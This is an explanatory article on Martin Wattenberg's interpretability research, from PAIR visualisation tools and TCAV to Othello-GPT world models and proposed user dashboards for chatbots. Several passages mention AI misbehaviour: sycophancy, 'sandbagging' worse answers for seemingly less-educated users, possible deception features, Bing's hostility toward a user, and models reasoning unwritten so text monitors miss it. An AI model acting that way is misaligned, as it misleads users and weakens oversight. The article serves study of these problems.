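# Martin Wattenberg's views on interpretability and transparency for AI users

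## How did Wattenberg come to interpretability, and what did he argue at Google?

Martin Wattenberg (born 1970) is an American computer scientist who became known for data visualization and later turned to neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots. He is a professor at Harvard and a co-founder of People + AI Research (PAIR), a Google group that studies how people interact with artificial intelligence. Much of his recent work is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and how that produces its output. He believes that these networks contain representations people can read, and that ordinary users, like researchers, should see some of them, on a display like a car's dashboard.

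Wattenberg has written almost all his work on the subject with co-authors, especially Fernanda Viégas, a designer by training who has worked with him since 2003. Most of the positions attributed to him are therefore shared with them.

### Career and the founding of PAIR

Wattenberg earned a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1996, with a thesis on dynamical systems, and then went into journalism. He designed interactive graphics for general readers at SmartMoney.com, a Dow Jones personal finance site. They included the Map of the Market (1998), which showed the share prices of hundreds of companies in a single picture. He moved to IBM in 2002 and founded its Visual Communication Lab in 2004. In 2007 he and Viégas helped create Many Eyes, a website that made visualization tools available to the public. The two started a studio, Flowing Media, in April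 2010 and joined Google four months later. He helped make visualizations there for products such as Search and YouTube before concentrating on machine learning, according to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

On 10 July 2017, Wattenberg and Viégas (2017), in *PAIR*, announced PAIR as a group for the "human side" of AI. They divided its research by audience. For engineers and researchers, they wanted better ways to build and understand machine-learning systems. For professionals such as doctors and farmers, they wanted systems that support their work. For everyday users, they asked about inclusion, new applications and whether PAIR could "democratize the technology behind AI". The announcement does not propose that everyday users should look inside a model.

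Harvard announced in November 2020 that it had hired Wattenberg from fall 2021 and Viégas from spring 2022. They planned to stop managing PAIR day to day but keep advising it, and Wattenberg is still a part-time member of the group, which is now part of Google DeepMind. In the announcement, Harvard SEAS's *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*, Wattenberg gave two motives of his own. He said that technology "should be a humanist endeavor", and that how deep learning works is a basic scientific problem that is appealing in itself and might even reveal something about the human mind. According to the abstract of a later solo MIT CSAIL talk, *Different ways of knowing AI*, he sees design and art, alongside mathematics and engineering, as ways to understand AI, and argues that combining them can broaden participation in the field.

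### Points and directions

The plainest introduction to how he thinks about neural networks is a keynote he and Viégas gave at the 2020 conference of RStudio, a statistics software company now called Posit. In the abstract, they asked what goes on inside a neural network and, "perhaps most important", how to design systems that serve people best. Posit's automatic transcript does not mark which of them is speaking, so its contents are attributed here to both.

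They began with pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels by 28. The brightness values of a picture's pixels form a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A neural network transforms such a list, layer by layer, into an output, such as the label "zebra". The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and those of any one layer also form a point in a space of many dimensions.

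In a word embedding, a program similarly assigns each word a point in a space, so that related words lie close together. Researchers who built embeddings were surprised to find that some directions in the space also had a meaning, such as one that matched the relation between a country and its capital. A direction here is a line through the space along which one human concept increases.

In the Posit keynote, the two speakers tried this on the word "science". They took its 100 nearest neighbours and arranged them along an axis from "man" to "woman". The axis is the difference *d* between the points for those two words, and the product *w* · *d* gives the position of each neighbour *w*, rising as *w* lies further toward "woman". The most male word was "technical". The words "religion", "author", "stories" and "psychology" fell on the female side, but so did "scientists". Among the neighbours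 of "math", "geometry" and "computational" fell toward "man", and "art" and "library" toward "woman".

Nobody had programmed these associations. They came from the large body of text used to build the embedding, and the speakers called the discovery of such biases "a sobering moment". The example suits their case well because a person with no training can see the problem at once, in ordinary words. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because a system that uses the embedding might or might not act on the associations it contains.

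Researchers have a tool for each half of that problem. A linear probe is a simple classifier that they train on a network's activations to test whether a given fact, such as whether a picture contains stripes, can be read from them. A successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses that fact. To test this, researchers use an intervention, in which they change activations while the network runs and check whether the output changes. Interventions are central to Wattenberg's later work on Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game.

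### Who gets to inspect a system

Before Viégas and Wattenberg looked inside neural networks, they worked on what surrounds them, starting with the training data. Facets, a tool PAIR released on the day the group launched, displays a dataset so that engineers can sort and filter it. In the Posit keynote, the speakers demonstrated it on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes that thousands of researchers use. They looked for pictures labeled "cat" that a classifier had rated very unlikely to be cats. One was a frog, so the classifier was right and the human label was wrong, in a dataset people had relied on for years. The speakers said engineers tend to debug the program first and often never look at the data.

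Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt took the argument to a wider public with a loan simulation in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*. They invented a bank that lends to anyone whose credit score is above a threshold. The page is undated, but it probably comes from about the same time as Hardt (2016), *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, which used the same example of loan repayment on 7 October 2016. The bank earns $300 when a customer repays a loan and loses $700 on a default, so lending pays only when the chance of repayment is above 70 percent. The customers belong to a blue group and an orange group, which are equally likely to repay but have different score distributions.

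The reader can move the thresholds by hand or choose a policy. If the bank maximizes profit, it holds the blue group to a higher standard. Applying one threshold to everyone removes that difference, but in the keynote's run of the simulation it gave loans to 81 percent of the blue customers who would have repaid and only 60 percent of the orange ones. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same fraction of each group, and here creditworthy blue customers lose out. Equal opportunity, which Hardt and two co-authors had proposed, requires the bank to lend to the same fraction of those in each group who would repay. Each rule could be called fair, but the bank cannot satisfy them all with these two groups. Wattenberg and colleagues point out that a bank can find thresholds to meet any one of the criteria, even without control over the scoring system. They do not expect mathematics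 alone to settle which criterion to choose.

The simulation spread widely online, and a criminal justice department in the United States wrote to request something similar for its own systems. According to the Posit keynote, that reaction led the group to build a tool for real models. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019), whose six authors include Wattenberg and Viégas, describes a graphical program in which a person edits one case and sees how the prediction changes. The program can also find the most similar case that got the opposite decision. To measure similarity, it divides the difference between two cases on each numeric feature by that feature's standard deviation, so that age and income count on a comparable scale, and then adds up the differences across all features.

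A group of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used this on police stops. They used a Boston police dataset of more than 150,000 encounters from 2011 to 2015 to train a simple classifier to imitate officers' decisions to frisk or search. For many of the people in the data, the most similar case with the opposite outcome differed only in the date, the time and the officer's identification number. The students had expected age, gender and race to matter, and they did, but the officer mattered most. The result is a strong lead about the department but not proof, because the students examined their classifier's imitation of the department's decisions rather than the decisions themselves.

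In the keynote, Viégas and Wattenberg said that nobody should need a doctorate in machine learning to ask such questions. Wexler and colleagues had at first hoped to reach journalists, activists and civil society groups. But users have to bring a trained model and a dataset, so the audience "ended up being more technical": computer science students, data scientists and product managers. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) still says that integrating the What-If Tool takes programming skills, though it calls the tool flexible.

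The tool also treats every model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. Wexler and colleagues chose this design because outsiders often can't access a model's internals and because it lets the tool work with almost any model. They named using internal information as a next step. The case for that step has since grown stronger. Lindsey (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that one reason to inspect activations is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only text may miss it.

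### Zebras and stripes

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) had already described a method for examining a model's internals, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Suppose an image classifier labels a picture "zebra" and someone wants to know why. The common answer at the time was a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to the label. Viégas and Wattenberg called this a bad answer in the keynote because people do not think in pixels. A better answer would be "It was striped, and that helped." TCAV produces this kind of answer in four steps.

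1. The analyst collects pictures of the concept, here stripes on ties, shirts and abstract patterns, none of them zebras, together with a set of random pictures.
2. The network processes both sets, and the analyst records the activations at one layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two clouds of points. The direction perpendicular to the boundary between them, pointing toward the stripes, is the concept activation vector, *v*.
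4. For each zebra picture *x*, the analyst computes how the network's zebra score *h* would respond to a tiny push of the activations *f*(*x*) along *v*. This is a directional derivative, *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive.

The third step is a linear probe. The fourth resembles an intervention, but the analyst only calculates the effect of an infinitesimal change to the activations and never runs the network with changed activations.

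Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, yields some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. For zebras, the test kept "striped" as the most important texture and removed a spurious high score for "dotted". The researchers also ran the method on two widely used classifiers and found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", although the networks had not been trained to label gender.

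Wattenberg and his co-authors designed their best experiment so that they could check TCAV against a known answer. They trained networks on pictures with captions inside the image, some of them wrong, and then removed the captions to see how much each network had depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched that result. Fifty people who judged the same question from saliency maps picked the more important concept 52 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. This result is damaging for saliency maps, but it is a weaker argument for TCAV as a tool for lay people, because the participants never saw TCAV scores. Wattenberg and his co-authors wanted a method that "requires little to no ML expertise", but they did not test whether TCAV met that goal.

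In a more recent objection to the whole family of methods, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations for untrained networks with random values. Kim and colleagues had cited the same problem against saliency maps. Their own significance test does not rule it out for TCAV, because the test varies the random pictures but not the network. Comparing the results with those from an untrained network would be the natural check.

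### A slider for "more stroma"

The TCAV paper describes a network that graded diabetic eye disease and often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that the network's "mild" grade was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease. The doctor who reviewed the result said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight, but TCAV could only measure the sign's influence.

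In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), again including Wattenberg and Viégas, built such a control for a different task. Pathologists who are unsure about a tissue sample like to look at similar samples from past patients. SMILY ("Similar Medical Images Like Yours") finds them by using a neural network to turn each image into a point in 128 dimensions, then returning the nearest neighbours. But images can be similar in many ways, so a doctor who cares about the shape of the glands may get images that match in some irrelevant respect.

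SMILY has tools for cropping an image and picking good examples, as well as sliders for medical concepts such as fused glands or stroma, the supporting tissue around the glands. Two pathologists labelled 100 images for each concept, and a linear classifier used the labels to find the concept's direction, as in TCAV. About 20 labels gave nearly the same direction. When a doctor moves a slider by half a unit, the program adds half the concept vector to the point for the query image and searches again from there. In a blind comparison, pathologists saw more of the intended concept in the shifted results in 99 percent of cases.

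SMILY was the first of the Google projects to give end users a control based on an internal direction. Facets had shown engineers their data, the What-If Tool had worked from inputs and outputs, and TCAV had given analysts a number. With SMILY, a doctor could ask for "more stroma" and get it without knowing anything about vectors. The slider changes the search but not the network's own computation, unlike the sliders in Wattenberg and Viégas's later chatbot prototype, TalkTuner.

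Twelve pathologists then tried the system on prostate images that colleagues had disagreed about. Each assessed three images with SMILY and three with a conventional interface, in random order. The conventional interface was also an image search, which showed a ranked grid of similar pictures without the refinement tools, although the speakers in the Posit keynote described it as a system that "gives you a prediction with a confidence level". The study therefore compares two ways of searching and provides no evidence about automated diagnosis.

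All twelve participants preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally". On seven-point scales, they rated the images it found as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7) and the effort as lower (2.8 against 3.3). They also thought the system was more capable (6.0 against 4.7). Cai and colleagues found no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy or confidence, but add that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

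The keynote claimed that such controls help doctors calibrate their trust, that is, trust the system when it deserves it. The study measured how much the doctors trusted SMILY, and that trust rose while accuracy did not measurably change. The participants' behavior is better evidence of calibration. When a result surprised them, some removed the feature they suspected and searched again to find out whether the algorithm had erred or they had missed something. But a doctor can also keep adjusting the search until the results agree with a first guess, and the authors identify this confirmation bias as a risk. One participant raised it unprompted, wondering how much of the answer was "me putting in my subjective interpretation hoping to get that response back".

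## Why does he think a network's internal representations can be read?

TCAV and SMILY worked because concepts that people already use, such as stripes or stroma, had matching directions inside networks that nobody had designed to contain them. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) generalised findings like these into a conjecture, the world model hypothesis. A world model is an internal representation of some part of the world that produced the network's input. According to the hypothesis, the important aspects of a network's behaviour depend on world models that people can interpret.

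Viégas and Wattenberg's main argument is that when researchers look for interpretable representations, "they often find them". Vision networks have neurons that respond to curves, lamps or floppy ears, and language networks encode grammar and the senses of words. One small network learned to multiply the elements of a mathematical group by representing them as matrices. Viégas and Wattenberg think these studies suggest the opposite of the "incredibly alien" inner workings that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected.

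They call the claim controversial, grant that the contrary view is plausible and say they do not regard the issue as settled. Their essay is about interface design, for which they need only some world models that have a general effect on behaviour. They write that a typical network may well combine interpretable models with "inscrutable memorized statistics". Experiments with very small networks suggest that the most important features may be the easiest to find, but they leave open whether this holds for large ones.

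The track record has a weakness, because people who look for patterns also find them where there are none. A successful search is good evidence only if the same search would fail in a network without the representation. Wattenberg's best-known work on the question, a study using the board game Othello, includes that comparison.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. To tell which moves are legal, a player has to know the colour of every disc, which a list of past moves does not show directly.

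For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, trained a small GPT, the type of network behind chatbots, only on such lists. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with no rules and no hint that a board existed. After it was trained on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained copy. A version trained on human championship games made illegal predictions 5.17 percent of the time. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent.

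In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), Kenneth Li, the study's first author, illustrates the next step with a parable that Wattenberg supplied. A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves and starts to call legal moves itself. It might have picked up superficial patterns, or it might be tracking the game. Then the players find two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like their board. One player secretly rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position.

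Finding the seeds corresponds to probing. Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 percent, not much better than the 27 to 29 percent for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, had an error rate of only 1.7 percent. Their error rate on an untrained network was 26.2 percent, so the probe's own power does not explain the result.

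To rearrange the seeds, the researchers changed the activations while the network ran. They chose a board *B*′ that differed from the current one in a single square, and moved the activations *x* in small steps until the probe reported *B*′:

*x*′ = *x* − *η* · ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*

Here *p*(*x*) is the probe's reading, *L* measures how far it is from *B*′, and *η* is the size of the step. They had to repeat the change at several layers, because later layers otherwise used unaltered information and partly undid it. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the new board, counting each missing or wrongly included move as an error. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors after the change, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the new board, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.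 The second test is more persuasive because the network could not have memorized which moves follow from a position that never occurs.

Li and colleagues also used the interventions to make maps of the board. They flipped each disc in the representation in turn and coloured its square by how much the flip changed the probability of the predicted move. For the network trained on random games, the squares that stood out were almost exactly those that made the move legal. The researchers suggest that an experienced player could guess from these maps what the network had learned to do.

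The board representation turned out to be linear, although they had concluded that it was essentially nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe works on the same network if it distinguishes "my disc" from "the opponent's disc" instead of black from white. The network predicts moves for both sides in turn, so "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and no single direction can represent black throughout a game. With the right categories, they could also change the network's predictions by adding a vector to its activations. The result fits with TCAV, which also represents concepts as directions. It also showed how easily researchers can miss a simple representation when their categories differ from the network's.

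In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout from all of them without labelled examples, with up to 99 percent accuracy.

Wattenberg's group also tried the approach on Stable Diffusion, a system that people use to make pictures. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Its training pictures carried no information about depth. In *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg used linear probes on its activations to read how far away each part of the scene was and which parts belonged to the main object. Both representations appeared in the early steps, when a person would see little but noise. The researchers could move the object in the finished picture by editing the representation of the foreground.

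In both studies, the researchers knew what to look for. An Othello board has 64 squares, each with three possible states, and depth is a familiar quantity. Li points out that for a real language model, researchers know at best a small fraction of the world model they would need to find.

### A neuron with three meanings

Without a known target, researchers often work in the other direction. They pick a neuron, collect the inputs that activate it most and try to guess what it represents. Wattenberg co-wrote an early warning about this method, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which studied a Google language model. The Quora questions that most strongly activated BERT's neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described people pulling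 things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings were unrelated.

The problem was widespread. Annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the groups of top sentences for neurons and 82 percent of those for random directions, compared with 14 percent of groups of randomly chosen sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different "meanings" across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, and partly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. As a result, the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be near each other and have something in common. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

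Wattenberg and his coauthors found some directions with a stable meaning, though not many. Within a single dataset, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily along a given neuron in about 27 percent of cases, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. The pattern held in all four datasets in 1.9 percent of cases, still far more than chance would produce across all four. They advise researchers to test every interpretation on several datasets. This applies to probes too, because a probe trained on one kind of text may find a direction that means something else in another.

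### What counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg had seen "heated conversations" about world models in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), they proposed a definition that researchers can test.

A network computes a function *f* from inputs *X* to outputs *Y*. The inputs come from a world *W* through an observation function *α*. For a robot vacuum cleaner, *W* is the living room and *α* is the camera. The definition splits the network at some layer, so that *f* = *f*₂ ∘ *f*₁: first *f*₁ turns the input into activations *Z*, then *f*₂ turns those into the output. The activations contain a world model *M* if there is a function *φ*₁ that simplifies the world into *M*, as a floor plan simplifies a room, and a readout *g* that recovers *M* from the activations, such that

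*φ*₁ = *g* ∘ *f*₁ ∘ *α*.

In other words, drawing the floor plan from the room itself gives the same result as pointing the camera at the room, running the first part of the network and reading the activations with *g*. Both *φ*₁ and *g* must be simple, because a complicated *g* could compute the floor plan itself, and its success would reveal little about the network. In practice *g* is often a linear probe, and *φ*₁ something a person can understand and apply.

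Wattenberg cites a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive or negative. Similarly, Othello-GPT was trained to predict moves in Othello, and its internal representations tracked the state of the board.

| | Sentiment neuron | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| World *W* | Reviewers and their feelings | A game of Othello |
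| Observation *α* | Writing and collecting reviews | Recording the moves |
| Input *X* | The text so far | The moves so far |
| World model *M* | The writer's sentiment | The state of each square |
| Readout *g* | The value of one neuron | A probe |
| Output *Y* | The next character | The next move |

The equation alone lets in trivial cases, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions. A world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input. Tables of how often words occur together, for example, contain rough linear directions for gender and for the relation between countries and capitals, like those Viégas and Wattenberg had shown in the Posit keynote. If a network receives such tables as input, finding those directions inside it doesn't show that it learned them. In Othello, a linear function of the move list is enough to determine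 whether a square is occupied, but not the colour of the disc, so only the colours test whether a network has learned a world model.

A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output either. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative has to represent sentiment somewhere, but Radford's network was trained only to predict characters, so its sentiment neuron is more surprising.

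The last condition, *causal*, excludes representations that the network never uses. If *f*₂ depends on only one part of the activations, a probe could find a perfect world model in the other part that has no effect on the output. The definition therefore requires *M* to predict at least some aspect of the output. Radford and colleagues had tested for such an effect by fixing the neuron's value. The network wrote negative reviews when the value was zero and positive ones when it was one, although the neuron does not determine the next character. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg reserve the term "causally complete" for a model that determines the whole output, and think it unlikely that anyone will find one in ChatGPT. They speculate that the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system is a set of local world models, each valid for some kinds of input, which is a more modest expectation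 than the 2023 hypothesis.

### Statistics, partial rules and dead salmon

The oldest objection comes from Bender and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that a language model stitches together word sequences from statistics about its training text, without reference to meaning. The definition replaces a dispute about "understanding" with a question that researchers can test for each network, though it does not refute this objection. The results for Othello-GPT are strong evidence that it is not just a collection of surface statistics. A large chatbot may still combine world models and statistics, as Viégas and Wattenberg had said from the start.

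A harder challenge comes from how networks behave. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through New York. The networks almost always chose valid turns. But when they reconstructed the street map that the routes implied, it contained streets that do not exist, and the networks performed badly when they had to take detours. Quanta Magazine's *"World Models," an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) calls such a patchwork of partial rules a "bag of heuristics".

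Li, Viégas and Wattenberg reply that they are asking how a system works inside, regardless of its accuracy. Their example is a program that plays back tic-tac-toe positions from a lookup table of every possible sequence of moves. It would predict each board perfectly, but they think it would be unhelpful to say that it had a model of the game. The example does show that behaviour alone cannot establish what is inside a system. The difficulty remains, though, because a network can contain a readable map and also follow rules that ignore it. They concede in an appendix that Othello-GPT uses "a variety of brittle heuristics" alongside its board. Their definition accepts approximate matches, and they treat such a match as evidence of a world model that explains only part of the behaviour. Anyone who relies on a readout needs to know how large that part is, but the definition sets no minimum.

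The "dead salmon" objection is that a probe can seem to find information in a network that has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues take the name from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses in its brain. They fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random values in place of trained ones, and a simple probe still predicted the sentiment better than chance. They recommend running every analysis on a randomized copy of the network as well. Li and colleagues had already done this with Othello-GPT, and the gap between 26.2 and 1.7 percent is too wide to be an artefact of this kind. The "learned" condition has the same purpose, and the 2025 definition includes a random function as a suggested control for cases where the input and the activations differ greatly in size.

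Méloux and colleagues consider this comparison a weak test. They worry more that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, and that interventions do not always decide between them, because a large network can have several mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour alone. The 2025 definition does not resolve this problem, because it requires only that a world model with the right properties exists, and two rival models could both qualify.

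### The 2026 dispute over legibility

In October 2026 the question reached a much larger audience. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) argued that researchers had given up on individual neurons too early. Many had accepted superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, had helped to establish that view but now thinks the classic examples were misread. One of them was a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a report in MIT Technology Review, he now says it detected a V shape that they share. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 percent of these halves have one main function.

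Reactions to the essay were divided. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 percent of how a top model works. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the Othello research with Wattenberg, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

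In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's companion paper, that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they fire. When they kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of the neurons in the parts of one model they tested, its prediction error rose by 2.9 percent. The blogger inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed for each word or word fragment grew about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore be harder to follow as a whole, even if its neurons are easy to describe individually.

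In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list the BERT illusion among the findings that turned researchers away from neurons. They looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. This weakens the case against neurons but doesn't contradict Bolukbasi and colleagues, who looked only at the sentences that activate a neuron.

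Wattenberg seems not to have commented publicly on the dispute. His position depends less on its outcome than Cammarata's does, because he and his co-authors mostly use probes to read directions, and a few reliable directions would be enough for their purpose. But a probe can find only what a researcher has thought to look for, as the mistake over black and white discs showed. If neurons are as easy to read as Cammarata believes, researchers could also find representations that nobody had thought to test for.

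## Why does he want AI systems to have dashboards for their users?

In Portuguese, a speaker usually has to choose a masculine or feminine form for the person they are addressing. Viégas and Wattenberg describe a Portuguese conversation in which a user asked ChatGPT for help choosing clothes for a formal event. ChatGPT addressed the user as a man until she mentioned that she was thinking of wearing a dress, then switched to the feminine. The user was apparently Viégas, since the slides for the lecture *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2024) label the turning point "I mention wearing a dress". In English, the grammar would not have shown the switch.

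They admit that the exchange proves little by itself. Any language model that takes in enough of the conversation would follow the statistics of its training text, "even a hypothetical giant Markov chain", a program that picks each word by how often it followed the preceding ones in that text. But they guess that the network had an internal representation of the user, including her gender, and that the dress changed its value. If so, she had an interest in seeing that representation.

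### The argument

A revised version of the 2023 essay, *Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), appeared in *The Bridge*, the US National Academy of Engineering's magazine. Both versions make the same four-step argument.

1. Neural networks contain interpretable models of the world.
2. Some of these models matter to the person using the system, above all the network's models of that person and of itself.
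3. Conversation may not reveal them, because there may be information about its internal processes that a system "cannot or will not express".
4. A chatbot should therefore have a second display beside the conversation that shows the state of these models in real time.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that people who see the display will understand it and make better decisions. The authors had no evidence for this in 2023.

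They call the network's internal representation of the person using it the User Model. It might contain facts such as age, gender or location. A 53-year-old Londoner asking for fashion advice would want to know if the chatbot was answering as though to a teenager in Cleveland, and the stakes are higher with medical or legal questions. The User Model might also contain an attitude towards the user. They conjecture that an internal judgement of this kind led Microsoft's Bing chatbot to tell someone in early 2023, "You have not been a good user".

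The System Model is the network's internal representation of itself. Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas avoid the term "self-model" because it suggests consciousness. Bing was describing itself when it went on to write, "I have been a good chatbot." Their main example of what a dashboard could show is whether the system is writing fiction or non-fiction, since language models learn from both and a reader should trust them differently. Other candidates are helpfulness, deception and variables that play a role similar to emotions. They expect specialised systems to need other readings, such as the preferred style in a programming assistant or the current genre in a tool for composers.

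### Ovens, locomotives and a Tesla

The argument for the fourth step is largely an analogy. Ovens have thermometers and cars have fuel gauges, so a network with 100 billion parameters surely needs instruments too. The announcement of a joint talk, Harvard's *From Victorian Trains to Chatbots* (2024), makes the same comparison with toasters. In the slides, Viégas and Wattenberg add that people have built powerful machines before without fully understanding them. Railways responded with pressure and water gauges, and with the dynamometer car, a "laboratory on wheels" whose staff recorded a locomotive's performance.

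These examples show that one or two well-chosen readings can help people run a complicated machine, but not that a neural network has such readings. The engineer who fits a pressure gauge already knows what pressure is, why it matters and how to check the gauge. A Tesla's touchscreen shows the surrounding cars and lanes using a model of the road that engineers designed. Wattenberg acknowledges this difference and replies that other networks contain models nobody designed, which will be just as valuable once researchers can read them. That reply depends on the first step of the argument.

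A Tesla driver can also compare the screen with the road, whereas a chatbot user who notices the wrong age on a dashboard can't tell whether the error lies in the network or in the probe that reads it. Changing the age and seeing whether the answers change could help settle that, so a dashboard with controls is easier to check than one without.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the TalkTuner prototype that Viégas and Wattenberg supervised, defends imprecise instruments with the example of early fuel gauges. Their needles swung wildly as the car moved, but drivers could still tell whether there was any fuel left. However, drivers could see from the swinging that the gauge was unreliable, and users may get no such warning from a probe, which can give the same wrong reading consistently and with high confidence.

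### Why not ask the chatbot?

In 2023, Viégas and Wattenberg thought that asking a chatbot the right questions might reveal useful information about its internal state. A year later, Chen and colleagues rejected this as a route to transparency because language models are "highly unreliable" at describing how they reached an answer, and often give explanations that sound convincing but are false. A system that tends to tell users what they want to hear could also do so when asked about itself. People also reveal things without saying them, and Viégas and Wattenberg point out that we learn to read a smile or a nervous drumming of fingers even though we can talk to each other.

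Anthropic has since described a case much like the Portuguese one. Early versions of its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined the model with two other networks, one that describes an activation in words and one that tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker, whereas a user would have seen only a puzzling reply. This led the researchers to faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

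Lindsey gives two examples of the trend toward unwritten reasoning: Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Warning lights

Viégas and Wattenberg want dashboards to include safety warnings, like a car's low-fuel light. If researchers can find a feature that shows when the system is judging the user negatively, the dashboard should highlight it. It should also warn users when the system is behaving badly, and Viégas and Wattenberg ask whether researchers could find features related to deception. A sudden change in any reading might also deserve attention. In their 2023 mock-up, an orange highlight marks a switch from factual to more fictional text.

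They speculate that such a display could have helped people avoid some of the trouble with Bing. Bing is a weak example, because it put its judgement into words. Sycophancy, in which a system adapts its views to please the user, is a better one, because the user sees only agreeable text. They call it less obvious and "more pernicious".

If a system did try to harm people, a readout would give users what Wattenberg calls "information asymmetry". They would know something about the system's internal state that the system itself might not be able to use.

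The 2023 text suggests that a display could show when a system was unsure whether it was talking to an adult or a child, so that the user could clarify. The 2025 text adds that "steerable dashboards" may be especially important for keeping children and other vulnerable users safe, but it does not specify who would steer them. A young child is unlikely to monitor a dashboard, so a parent, a school or the company would probably have to set the controls. That may be sensible protection, but it is different from transparency for the person in the conversation.

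### Seeing whom the advice is for

Chen and colleagues concentrate on fairness. They cite earlier research on sycophancy based on a user's politics or demographic group, and on "sandbagging", in which a chatbot may give worse answers to people who seem less educated. Someone who gets a worse answer can't easily tell, because she never sees the answer someone else would have got.

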